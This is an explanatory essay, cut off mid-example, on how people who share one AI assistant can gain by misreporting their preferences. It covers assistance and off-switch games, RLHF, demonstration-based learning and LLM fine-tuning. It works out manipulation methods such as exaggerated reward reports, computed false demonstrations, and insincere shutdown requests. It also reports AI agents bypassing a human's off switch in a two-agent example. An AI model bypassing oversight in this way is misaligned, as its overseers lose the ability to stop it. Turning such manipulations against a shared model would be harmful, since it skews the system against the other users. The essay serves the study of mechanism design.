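# Strategic misreporting by people who share one AI assistant

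## One assistant, several people with different wishes

Strategic misreporting means misstating one's own wishes to get a better outcome. Economists and voting theorists know it from auctions, where a bidder may understate what a painting is worth to them, and from elections, where a voter may abandon a favourite who cannot win. The same problem arises when several people share one AI assistant. The assistant learns what each person wants mostly from that person, then does something that affects them all, so anyone who sees this can distort what they tell it.

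A *principal* (a term from economics) is a person the assistant acts for. A *report* is anything a principal gives the assistant as evidence of their wishes, such as a statement, a rating, a vote, a demonstration of how to do a task, or a request to shut down.

Shared assistants of this kind are already on sale. Amazon gives the example of a family dinner for which its household assistant, Alexa+, suggests a restaurant, remembering that one parent loves pizza, the daughter is vegetarian and the other parent eats gluten-free. According to Fortune (2025), the company also wants Alexa+ to remember which of each family member's restaurant suggestions were vetoed.

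A fuller case comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, who collected 50 real group chats in which an assistant took part. One chat belongs to nine people planning a trip. On April 15 one of them proposes meeting at 7:30 in the morning on May 1, and another adds a rule that anyone who doesn't show up pays the group ¥500. The next day a third suggests leaving on April 30 to avoid the rush, at about ¥50 more each, and the group agrees. The assistant's job is to keep up: when someone asks for a reminder about tickets, it should use the new date and count all nine travellers. (This is hard enough. A system with the whole chat in view scored 0.505 on requests that depended on a single remembered fact, and 0.303 where the chat held conflicting ones.)

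But the nine settled the date among themselves. If they had instead each told the assistant privately how well either date suited them and let it choose, a member who slightly preferred May 1 would have had a reason to say that April 30 was impossible.

At work the disagreement can be sharper. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a chief executive orders an assistant to halt development of a new model and an engineer asks it to carry on. In their formal model, the assistant picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. They tested 26 language models and found that even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users conflicted. But they fixed the weights and utilities beforehand, so no model had to find out how strongly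 the engineer really wanted to continue, and the engineer would have gained nothing by exaggerating.

### One principal

The standard model of an assistant that does have to find out is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under the name in their title. It has two players, a human and a machine. The human has a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how good it is for them, and only the human knows it. The machine starts with no more than a probability distribution over what that function might be. Yet both players receive the same payoff, namely the human's. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use a very bare version that repeats three steps:

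1. The human observes their own current preference and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both collect the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

When the human and the assistant share a payoff, a human who misleads the assistant lowers their own score. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, and nobody has to write teaching or learning into the goals. The game is still hard to play, but because of computation rather than deceit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of strategies would earn in the long run.

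Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon stated the point about honesty as a proposition in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and restated it later that year in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, the human sends the assistant a list of comparisons. For example, the human compares amounts of butter in a risotto, preferring 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 to 5, and the assistant fits a curve of the human's taste to these answers. For each pair, the human can name the first, name the second or declare the two indistinguishable, so *n* pairs allow 3ⁿ possible messages, exactly one of which is honest. The proposition is that sending the honest message is always best for the human. The assistant does whatever is best according to the taste it infers, so a human who misreports their preferences gets a risotto made to the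 wrong taste.

People whose choices are noisy are an exception. Suppose a person would be better off with a new recipe than with the old one, but a random error of judgement will make them pick the old one when the assistant asks. Benavoli and colleagues argue that if the person knows this in advance, their best message is one that makes the assistant rank the old recipe higher too. This is odd because "best" here seems to depend on what the person is about to choose rather than on what would be good for them. The researchers expect the exception to disappear when human and assistant meet repeatedly, since it depends on the particular error the person makes on one occasion, but they leave the proof to later work.

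Honesty in this setting also needn't be literal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies while a machine watches, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.49, a human who ignored the machine would make two staples. A machine that started with no information about θ would then infer only that θ is below 0.5, work with the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. The 92 staples are worth 0.51 each, or about 46.9 in total. If the human instead makes one of each, the machine takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

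The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains about 4 in the second. Strictly speaking, the demonstration misleads, since the assistant's estimate is now 0.5 and the true value is 0.49. But choosing two staples would have left the estimate at 0.25, much further from the truth. Misleading the assistant in this way harms neither of them, because their payoffs are identical.

### The off switch

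An off switch is one more channel through which a human tells an assistant something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an assistant would leave that channel open. Their assistant has a single action in view, worth *U* to the human. *U* may be negative, and the assistant doesn't know it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth *U*.
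- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or presses the off switch, for 0.

A rational human in this game stops the action when *U* is below zero and otherwise lets it proceed. The paper's first theorem is that waiting for such a human is at least as good for the assistant as either of its other moves. Waiting is strictly better than both if the assistant gives nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

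Suppose an assistant thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its principal and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, the human approves the action in the good case and switches the assistant off in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The extra 2 is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents. More generally, the human allows an action if it is good for them and stops it if it is bad, and an assistant that aims only at their good is better off not taking a bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the familiar result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value, with the human's decision as the information.

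The theorem relies on the assumptions that waiting has no downside and that the human makes no mistakes. The paper's own counterexample to relying on the switch is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red button would be irresponsible, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the result can fail even with a perfectly rational human, if the human and the assistant see different parts of the situation.

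For misreporting, the more important condition is that the assistant has only one principal. The switch is useful to the assistant because a person's choice to press it or not reveals whether *U* is negative. With one principal, the assistant can safely rely on that choice, since a false press would harm the person who made it. With two, an action can be good for both taken together but bad for one of them, and that person may press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as one of the complications they leave for future work.

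### Several principals

The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had already floated the idea of a machine that serves a group with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, worked it out, and a second paper under the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), refined it. In a *multi-principal assistance game* there are *n* principals, each with a private reward function: u₁ for the first, u₂ for the second, up to uₙ. The assistant knows none of them. Each principal hands in a report, which in these papers is a demonstration of the task, and a fixed rule *g* turns the whole set of reports into one policy, a plan of action that everybody then has to live with. Such a rule is a *mechanism*. (In some mechanisms the rule sets payments as well.)

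The principals may want different things, so the model uses a *social welfare function*, W, to combine their *n* utilities into a single number for the assistant to maximise. The utilitarian choice of W is the sum of the utilities, and the egalitarian choice is the minimum, the utility of whoever does worst. These can lead to different decisions. If one restaurant is worth 10 to the first member of a household and 1 to the second, and another is worth 5 and 4, the first restaurant has the higher sum (11 against 9) but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 1).

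Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale, on which one person's 10 means as much as another's. Choices alone don't provide one because, as Benavoli and colleagues note, comparisons between options show only how a person ranks them, not how strongly they prefer one to another. Some convention is therefore needed, and for part of their analysis Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over all the options add up to 1.

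To compare the two sides' aims, we write rᵢ for principal *i*'s report and r₋ᵢ for the reports of all the others.

- The assistant looks for the policy π that maximises W(u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)).
- Principal *i* looks for the report rᵢ that maximises uᵢ(g(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)).

With a single principal, W is just u₁, so both lines aim at the same quantity, as in the one-principal game. With two or more, they aim at different quantities. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three possible actions. The first person values the actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so an assistant that knows the true values and maximises their sum takes the middle action, which is neither person's favourite. Each person would gain 0.2 if the assistant chose their favourite instead, and each can influence the choice only through their report.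 The paper describes the game as "no longer fully cooperative".

This problem is separate from the question of how W should weigh people against each other, which philosophers and economists have debated for more than two hundred years. Even if the *n* principals agreed on W, the assistant would still have to learn their utilities from the same people who stand to gain by distorting them. A principal doesn't need bad character to have this incentive. Even if uᵢ includes concern for the others, the incentive remains as long as what the principal wants, all things considered, differs from what W measures. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, accordingly classes aligning AI with conflicting parties as a problem of mechanism design as well as optimisation.

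The designer would like a rule under which the lever is useless. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no principal can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose for simplicity that a report is a statement of one's whole utility function, so that the honest report of principal *i* is uᵢ itself. Then the requirement is

uᵢ(g(uᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ))

for every principal *i*, every true utility function uᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and every set of reports r₋ᵢ from the others. The left side is what the principal gets by telling the truth and the right side what they get by reporting something else, both measured by their true utility. (If the rule involves chance, expected utilities take the place of utilities.) The inequality has to hold even when the others are lying, so a principal under a strategyproof rule has no need to guess what anyone else will do.

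Fickinger and colleagues use a closely related condition. They call a mechanism *straightforward* if every principal has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, whether or not that strategy is the honest one. This suits demonstrations, where it isn't always obvious which demonstration counts as honest. A designer can convert a straightforward mechanism into a strategyproof one by asking people for their utilities and playing the best strategy on their behalf. A weaker requirement is that honesty be best on average, provided the others are honest. *Incentive compatibility* is the general name for all these conditions.

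Strategyproofness concerns only incentives, so a useless rule can satisfy it. An assistant that ignores every report and books the same restaurant each Friday is strategyproof, because misreporting can't change the booking. If the assistant instead believes every report and maximises the sum of the reported utilities, a person can sometimes get a result they prefer by exaggerating, so that rule isn't strategyproof.

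## How a principal gains by exaggerating

Two people share an assistant that plans their holiday. The first cares only about time on the beach, and the second only about time in museums. The assistant can choose between two plans. Plan *a* splits the holiday equally between the beach and museums. Plan *b* gives three quarters of the holiday to the beach and the rest to travel.

The numbers, but not the holiday, come from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes each option by its *features*, which are (1/2, 1/2) for *a* and (3/4, 0) for *b*. It describes each person's tastes by weights on those features, which are (1, 0) for the first person and (0, 1) for the second. An option's utility for a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight on it.

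If both people report their true weights, an assistant that maximises the sum of reported utilities chooses *a*, and the first person gets 1/2. The first person could instead report (1, −1), claiming to dislike museums as much as they like the beach.

| | Plan *a* | Plan *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First person's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second person's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
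| First person's reported utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total that the assistant computes | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The assistant now chooses *b*. The first person's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second person's drops from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. Economists call a loss that one person's choice imposes on another an externality. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for the effects of misreporting to a shared model.

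The first person told the truth about the beach but invented an objection to museums, which they don't care about. (Falsely reporting a wish to have the assistant shut down can work in the same way.) Any reported weight on museums below −1/2 would have had the same effect. The first person could also have reported no preference about museums and a weight above 2 on the beach. A designer might try to prevent this exaggeration by rescaling all reports to the same length, so that nobody gains influence by reporting larger weights. Rescaling doesn't prevent the invented objection, though. The report (0.6, −0.8) has length 1, just like the honest (1, 0), and it still puts *b* ahead, by 0.45 to 0.4.

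People rarely give an assistant a list of weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues study *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method in which people compare pairs of outputs and training pushes a language model towards the kind they prefer. The method infers how strongly someone feels from how consistently they answer. Under the usual statistical model, a person with the weights (1, 0) picks *b* over *a* about 56 per cent of the time, and one with the weights (1, −1) does so about 68 per cent of the time. So the liar only has to answer somewhat more one-sidedly than their true preferences would lead them to.

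The same report can also manipulate an egalitarian assistant. In a second example from the paper, the second person has weights (1/2, 1/2), so plan *a* gives each person 1/2, while *b* gives the first 3/4 and the second 3/8. The assistant should choose *a* because its minimum is higher. But if the first person reports (1, −1), *a* appears to give them nothing and the assistant switches to *b*, so a person can gain under this rule by appearing worse off than they are.

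Both examples assume that the assistant keeps track of who said what. Ordinary RLHF instead pools everyone's comparisons, and Kleine Buening and colleagues point to earlier work showing that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. People can exaggerate under this rule too. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two falsely report B, C, A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. They exaggerate without reporting any strength of feeling, by moving their favourite's main rival to the bottom.

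### One liar among many

The lie about the museums costs the pair a quarter of their total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the damage can be far greater, and that in the worst case a single misreporting principal can bring the total from near its maximum to near zero. Their construction uses three features and two actions. With eleven principals and convenient numbers it looks like this:

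- Ten principals care only about the first feature, with a weight of 1 each.
- The eleventh cares only about the second feature, also with a weight of 1.
- Nobody cares about the third feature.
- Action *a* has the features (0.9999, 0, 0), and action *b* has (0, 0.01, 0.99995).

Action *a* is worth 9.999 in total and *b* is worth 0.01, all of it to the eleventh principal, who gets nothing from *a*. This principal reports the weights (0, 0, 10), in other words a passion for the one feature that nobody cares about. The reported total for *b* becomes 9.9995, just above 9.999, and the assistant chooses it. The true total is now 0.01. With a smaller number in place of 0.01 the outcome gets worse still, as close to zero as one likes. (The paper defines welfare as an average but uses the sum in this proof. The ratio between the good and the bad outcome is the same either way.)

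This is a worst case that depends on the honest principals having weak preferences. The method accepts weights up to a maximum length, here 10, and each of the ten honest principals feels only a tenth as strongly as that. If they all felt as strongly as the method allows, the total for *a* would be about 100 and one liar couldn't outweigh them. The liar also gains so little that the bother of lying might put them off.

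I take from the example that the harm to the others needn't be proportional to the liar's gain. The other reports don't help expose the lie either, because one person can value the third feature even if everyone else is indifferent to it. Making the rule strategyproof can also reduce welfare, since with *k* principals such a rule may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare.

### False demonstrations

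A principal can also exaggerate when showing the assistant what to do instead of telling it. Fickinger and colleagues worked out how for a common family of methods that learn from demonstrations. These methods describe a demonstration τ by its *feature count* φ(τ), the total amount of each feature it contains. They model people as more likely to give a demonstration the more reward it brings. Specifically, the probability of τ is proportional to e raised to the power ω·φ(τ), where ω is a list of weights, as in the holiday example, and the dot means multiplying each feature's weight by its count and adding up the results.

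The method pools the demonstrations of all *N* principals and looks for the single ω that makes the pool most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

ω·(φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) − N log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible paths add up to 1. At the best ω the slope of this expression is zero. The slope of log Z(ω) is the average feature count that the model expects under ω, so the condition becomes

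expected feature count = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

Hence the name *feature matching*: the learned behaviour contains, on average, as much of each feature as the average demonstration did.

A strategic principal can work backwards from this. Let F be the feature count of the behaviour that would suit them best, and let S be the sum of the feature counts that the others have demonstrated. If their own demonstration has feature count x, the average is (x + S)/N. They want this to equal F, so they should aim for

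x = N·F − S.

That is *N* times their own ideal, minus what the others contributed.

Suppose two people are showing a robot how to divide an hour of gardening. One wants 40 minutes on the vegetables and 20 on the lawn. The other demonstrates 20 on the vegetables and 40 on the lawn. If both are honest, the robot averages their demonstrations and learns to spend 30 minutes on each. But the first person can act as if the lawn didn't matter to them, demonstrating 2 × 40 − 20 = 60 minutes on the vegetables and 2 × 20 − 40 = 0 on the lawn. The average is then 40 and 20, which is what the first person wanted.

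The formula can give a target that is impossible to demonstrate. If a third person also demonstrates 20 and 40, the first person's target for the vegetables is 3 × 40 − 40 = 80 minutes, but the hour has only 60. The first person does best by spending the whole hour on them, which brings the average to about 33 minutes. People can demonstrate only what they are able to do, which limits exaggeration in a way that statements don't.

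The liar therefore looks for the feasible demonstration whose feature count comes closest to N·F − S. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, checking every path would mean considering about 10²⁴ sequences. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this search by solving for the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step, rather than for whole paths. There are only as many of these probabilities as there are combinations of state, action and step. The rules of the environment become linear equations requiring that the probability flowing into each state equals the probability flowing out. The feature count is also linear in these probabilities, so the task is to minimise a squared distance under linear constraints. Standard methods do this in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty of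 computing a manipulation, which some researchers on voting have hoped would protect a system, therefore offers no protection here.

The liar needs to know S, and so must have seen or guessed what the others demonstrated. The calculation finds the nearest feature count, which usually tracks the liar's utility but isn't the same thing, so Fickinger and colleagues call their solver's answer an approximate best response in their first paper on these games.

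That paper also tries the attack out, on a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Two simulated principals each give one demonstration, and a robot learns from the two together. The solver looks for the second principal's best demonstration, counting both the reward that this principal collects while demonstrating and the effect on what the robot learns. The second principal's true weights are (0.9, 1, 0) throughout, and the experiment pairs them with two different partners:

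- The first partner has the weights (0, 0, 1) and so cares only about the feature that is worthless to the second principal. The solver finds a false demonstration that beats the honest one.
- The other partner has the weights (1, 0, 0). Here honesty is still best.

The difference probably arises because the squares the other partner wants are also worth 0.9 to the second principal, so their interests conflict little. Whatever the reason, the same person with the same tastes does best by being honest with one partner and dishonest with another. No single demonstration is best whatever the other person does, so the method isn't straightforward in the sense defined earlier. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because it covers only one small grid and two pairings, with a solver in place of people. Fickinger and colleagues add in their second paper that their solver found the false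 demonstration very quickly.

### Fine-tuning without payments

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for one important class of methods, a principal is hardly less dangerous for knowing nothing about the others' reports. The paper considers a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a *reward model*, a function that scores every possible answer. The company then trains the model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

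The scores can't be negative, and each group's scores must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1. That rules out the crudest exaggeration, since no group can claim that an answer is worth a thousand. The theorems also set aside the simple lie of overstating one's size. And they assume that the trained model keeps at least some chance of giving every possible answer, which excludes extreme cases where reports would hardly change anything. Under these conditions and without payments, Sun and colleagues find the following:

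- If a group scores every answer the same, honesty is optimal, because nothing it reports can make it better or worse off.
- If a group has at least two different scores and its lowest is above zero, some false report is strictly better than the truth, whatever the other groups report.
- If its lowest score is already zero, the result is weaker. For a smooth, strongly convex penalty, the theorem gives a function that estimates how the group's true benefit responds to a small change in each reported score. If this function isn't zero for every answer, the group can gain by moving some score up or down.

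In the second case, the principal lies by giving their least favourite answer a lower score than it deserves. If scores must add up to 1, they add the difference to their favourite answer's score. The model then produces the least favourite answer less often and the others more often.

Suppose a marketing department and a legal department share a writing assistant that can answer in a lively or a cautious way. Marketing's true scores for these are 1 and 0.5, and legal's are 0.2 and 1. The departments are the same size, and the original model gives each answer half the time. The penalty is the usual one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a strength of 0.2). With honest reports, the trained model gives the lively answer 18 per cent of the time. If marketing reports a score of 0 for the cautious answer instead of 0.5, this rises to 73 per cent. Marketing's true expected score rises from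 0.59 to 0.87, legal's falls from 0.85 to 0.42, and the total drops from about 1.45 to 1.28. Marketing exaggerates only by understating its score for the cautious answer, since the lively answer already had the maximum score.

The third case is less settled than the second. The condition on the function is sufficient for a profitable lie, and Sun and colleagues argue that it will nearly always hold, but they don't prove that it always does. Still, the theorems together leave few cases in which honesty is a group's best strategy when a system maximises the groups' total reward and charges them nothing.

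The paper backs this up with tests on Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta. In one test, one group wants harmless answers and the other wants humorous ones. In another, the groups want different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. A group can lie in two ways. It can multiply its reported size, or it can exaggerate its own reward model and subtract some of the other group's, for instance by reporting twice its own scores minus the other's. Both lies raised the group's true benefit, and bigger lies raised it more. The paper's proposed payment rule cancelled the gain. The second lie has the same form as the earlier examples. The report (1, −1) about the holiday was the first person's weights minus the second's, and with two demonstrators the best false demonstration is twice one's own ideal minus the other's contribution.

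These tests are simpler than a real service would be. To save computation, Sun and colleagues trained one model per reward, blended these models in various proportions and picked the blend that did best on the reported scores, rather than retraining the model for every report. The groups were also synthetic, so the tests show that a group would benefit from lying but not whether real people would lie.

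### Tay

Fickinger and colleagues' real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned to converse from the tweets it received, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist remarks into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues see several problems in this case. The people supplying the data knew they could use it to steer the system. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, whereas the users mostly wanted to be entertained. The pranksters also wanted a kind of entertainment that other users didn't, and they got it by sending many extremely racist messages.

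The extreme messages pranksters sent to Tay fit the account of exaggeration quite well. If a system settles on something like the average of its inputs, a person who wants to shift the average a little has reason to send something extreme, like the gardener who ignores the lawn for an hour. Sending many messages is closer to stuffing a ballot box than to misstating a preference, and the calculation of the best false demonstration doesn't cover it. It's also unclear that the pranksters misreported anything. Perhaps they wanted to see a racist chatbot, in which case they were sincere, and the fault lay in letting them count as principals at all. Tay shows that a few determined people can quickly change a shared system a lot, but it is a weaker example of people overstating their wishes to get a better compromise.

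### What people do

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what people believed about the system. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it, 657 of whom remained in the analysis. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third group got no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed.

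People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered. In a second comparison, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general population's tastes. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

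In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do something similar on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like because they worry about getting too many similar ones. Others keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in private mode.

If people were adjusting their behaviour to get better recommendations, one would expect information about the algorithm to matter most to those who were going to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong sign of this. They suggest that people relied on habits from other platforms, where they assume that likes count for a lot.

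The bigger limitation here is that no participant shared a recommender with anyone else. A listener who presses "like" more often because the algorithm gives weight to likes helps it learn, much like the human in the paperclip example who makes one of each item. Even a person who hides a guilty pleasure takes nothing from other listeners. The study does show that ordinary users form a theory of how a system learns from them and adjust their signals accordingly. A principal needs that skill to misreport, but may not be willing to use it against other people.

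Bargaining experiments come a little closer to the case of a shared assistant, because people in them teach an AI how to treat others. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed how they played to teach it the behaviour they wanted. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, a related paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool, reports that people even gave up reward to do this, which a responder in this game does by turning down an offer.

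For the sake of fairness, these people misrepresented how they would normally play. Their motive is encouraging, but the data are still inaccurate. As Lauren Treiman says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, "other people might have different agendas." I know of no experiment among these in which several people with conflicting wishes reported to one assistant and could gain at each other's expense, so I can only guess how common selfish misreporting is.

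### When nobody has chosen the rule

The calculations so far assume that principals know how the assistant combines their reports. They often can't know this when the assistant is a general-purpose language model, because nobody has told the model which method to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tests what three models do without such instructions. Each task gives a model two people's ratings of five options and asks for one joint recommendation. The relevant tasks are those where the utilitarian rule (highest total rating) and the egalitarian rule (highest minimum rating) lead to different options.

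When the request did not specify a rule, the models still recommended a single option in at least 93 per cent of these tasks. The rule their choice matched depended on the model and the data. Du used random ratings in one experiment and real film ratings in another, and repeated 250 of the random-rating tasks with identical prompts.

| Model | Chose the highest total (random ratings) | Chose the highest total (film ratings) | Changed its choice on repetition |
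|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

The percentages describe which option the model picked, and Du does not infer that the model was following the corresponding rule. All three models applied either rule without error when Du named it, so the variation doesn't come from a lack of ability. When told that they shouldn't decide how to trade off the two people's wishes, the models almost always described what each approach would lead to and asked the users which one they wanted.

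One might hope that this unpredictability keeps people honest, as they can't work out the best lie for a rule they don't know. Du's participants were just lists of ratings and never lied, but one of the published tasks is enough to test the idea by hand. The ratings run from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

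When both users rate honestly, option C has the highest total, 10, and option D has the highest minimum, 4. If the first user, who wants D, instead rates it 10 and everything else 0, D wins under both rules, with a total of 14 and a minimum of 4. If the first user is honest and the second, who wants C, rates it 10 and everything else 0, C wins under both rules. So in this task, either user can get their preferred option by exaggerating, without knowing the rule, as long as the other is honest.

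If both users lie this way, C and D tie at a total of 10, and under the egalitarian rule all five options tie at a minimum of 0. The assistant can no longer tell that D is a tolerable compromise, worth 4 to each user. Under the egalitarian rule, it could just as easily recommend A, which is worth nothing to the first user and 4 to the second.

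## False statements about wanting the assistant shut down

In the examples so far, the assistant always had to pick something, such as a holiday plan or one of five rated options. An assistant with an off switch can instead do nothing, so its principals can also misstate whether they want it shut down.

In the off-switch game, shutdown is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have chosen any number, because only the differences in value between outcomes affect a decision. The same convention works for several people if each person's values are measured relative to the value they place on shutdown. A principal who values a plan at −6 is then asking for shutdown over that plan, and one who values every available plan below 0 is asking for shutdown outright.

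Benavoli and colleagues liken shutdown to an "emergency stop", whose utility doesn't depend on the task at hand. Shutdown is therefore a convenient false demand, since a person can make it without knowing anything about the alternatives. Designers also have good reason to give requests for shutdown extra weight, because an assistant that took them lightly would be dangerous. An insincere request gets the same extra weight, because nobody else can see how much the person really wants the assistant to stop.

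(Setting shutdown at 0 is a simplification. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that receives the order to shut down while painting its principal's car and might spill paint if it stopped at once. If stopping halfway is worse than never having started, a false request does more harm than the examples below suggest.)

No published off-switch model appears to include several humans. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AI systems but only one human, who follows a fixed strategy and so can't scheme. The human in Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game may have several utility functions in mind, but these belong to one undecided person, not to several people with opposed interests. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) review the earlier models in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* and leave settings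 with several principals, which they expect to be harder still, to future work.

Their own result concerns several AI systems under one human, but something similar can happen among principals. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other agent is off, each prefers to ask the manager before launching. If both are active, an agent that asks risks the manager allowing only the other campaign. Both therefore launch without asking, and by their own estimates they get −0.10 and 0.10, instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they would have got if both had asked.

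With no model of several humans to draw on, the two examples below use invented numbers and serve only as illustrations.

### Continue or stop

Three housemates share an assistant that runs a cleaning robot at night. One is a light sleeper and values continuing at −6. The other two like waking up to clean floors and value it at +2 and +3. The total is −1, so the assistant should stop.

Suppose the assistant adds up the housemates' reports, each between −10 and +10, and continues if the total is above 0. The housemate at +2 can reverse the decision alone by reporting any number above 3. The light sleeper can respond by reporting −10, but the assistant will still continue if the other two reports add up to more than 10.

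| | Honest report | Report at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Light sleeper | −6 | −10 |
| Second housemate | +2 | +10 |
| Third housemate | +3 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | +10 |
| Decision | Stop | Continue |

None of the three has to guess what the others will do. With only two possible outcomes, a higher report can never hurt someone who wants the robot to continue, and a lower one can never hurt someone who wants it to stop. Going to the cap is therefore always at least as good as any other report. If the cap is *c*, and *p* people want to continue while *q* want to stop, the total is

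*c* × *p* − *c* × *q* = *c*(*p* − *q*),

which is above 0 exactly when *p* is larger than *q*. The sum has turned into a majority vote. Changing the cap from 10 to 100 makes no difference, because everyone moves to the new limit.

The housemates lose only 1 in total here, but could lose much more. If the light sleeper's true value were −10 and the others' were +0.1 each, the true total would be −9.8 and the robot would still run every night. Exaggeration removes the protection that the scale from −10 to +10 was supposed to give people who feel strongly when the majority hardly cares.

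The assistant could ask each person for a yes or a no. This vote is strategyproof, since people who vote against their own wishes can only help the outcome they don't want, and it leads to the same decision without anyone lying. Taking the median of the reports doesn't help the light sleeper either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends median-based procedures for choosing numerical thresholds that an AI system must meet, because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. But the median of −6, 2 and 3 is 2, so the robot continues even if everyone is honest. If the number of people is odd and none of them is indifferent, the median is above 0 exactly when a majority wants to continue.

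Research on elections has found a similar result with more than two options. *Overstating* shows that strategic voters in large elections exaggerate the intensity of their preferences, and that different voting rules then have the same equilibria. *Preference intensity representation* shows that two rules that add up points are equivalent in this way if they offer the same extreme ballots, apart from a change of scale. Neither result fully holds in small electorates, where voters no longer need to overstate. The housemates' case works in a small group because they have only two options. With two people and three options, each person's best lie depends on what the other reports.

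### Two plans and an off switch

Anna and Ben share an assistant that can spend the weekend on plan *a* or plan *b*, or shut down. Anna values *a* at 5 and *b* at 2. Ben values *a* at 3 and *b* at 5. If both are honest, *a* totals 8 and *b* totals 7, so the assistant chooses *a*.

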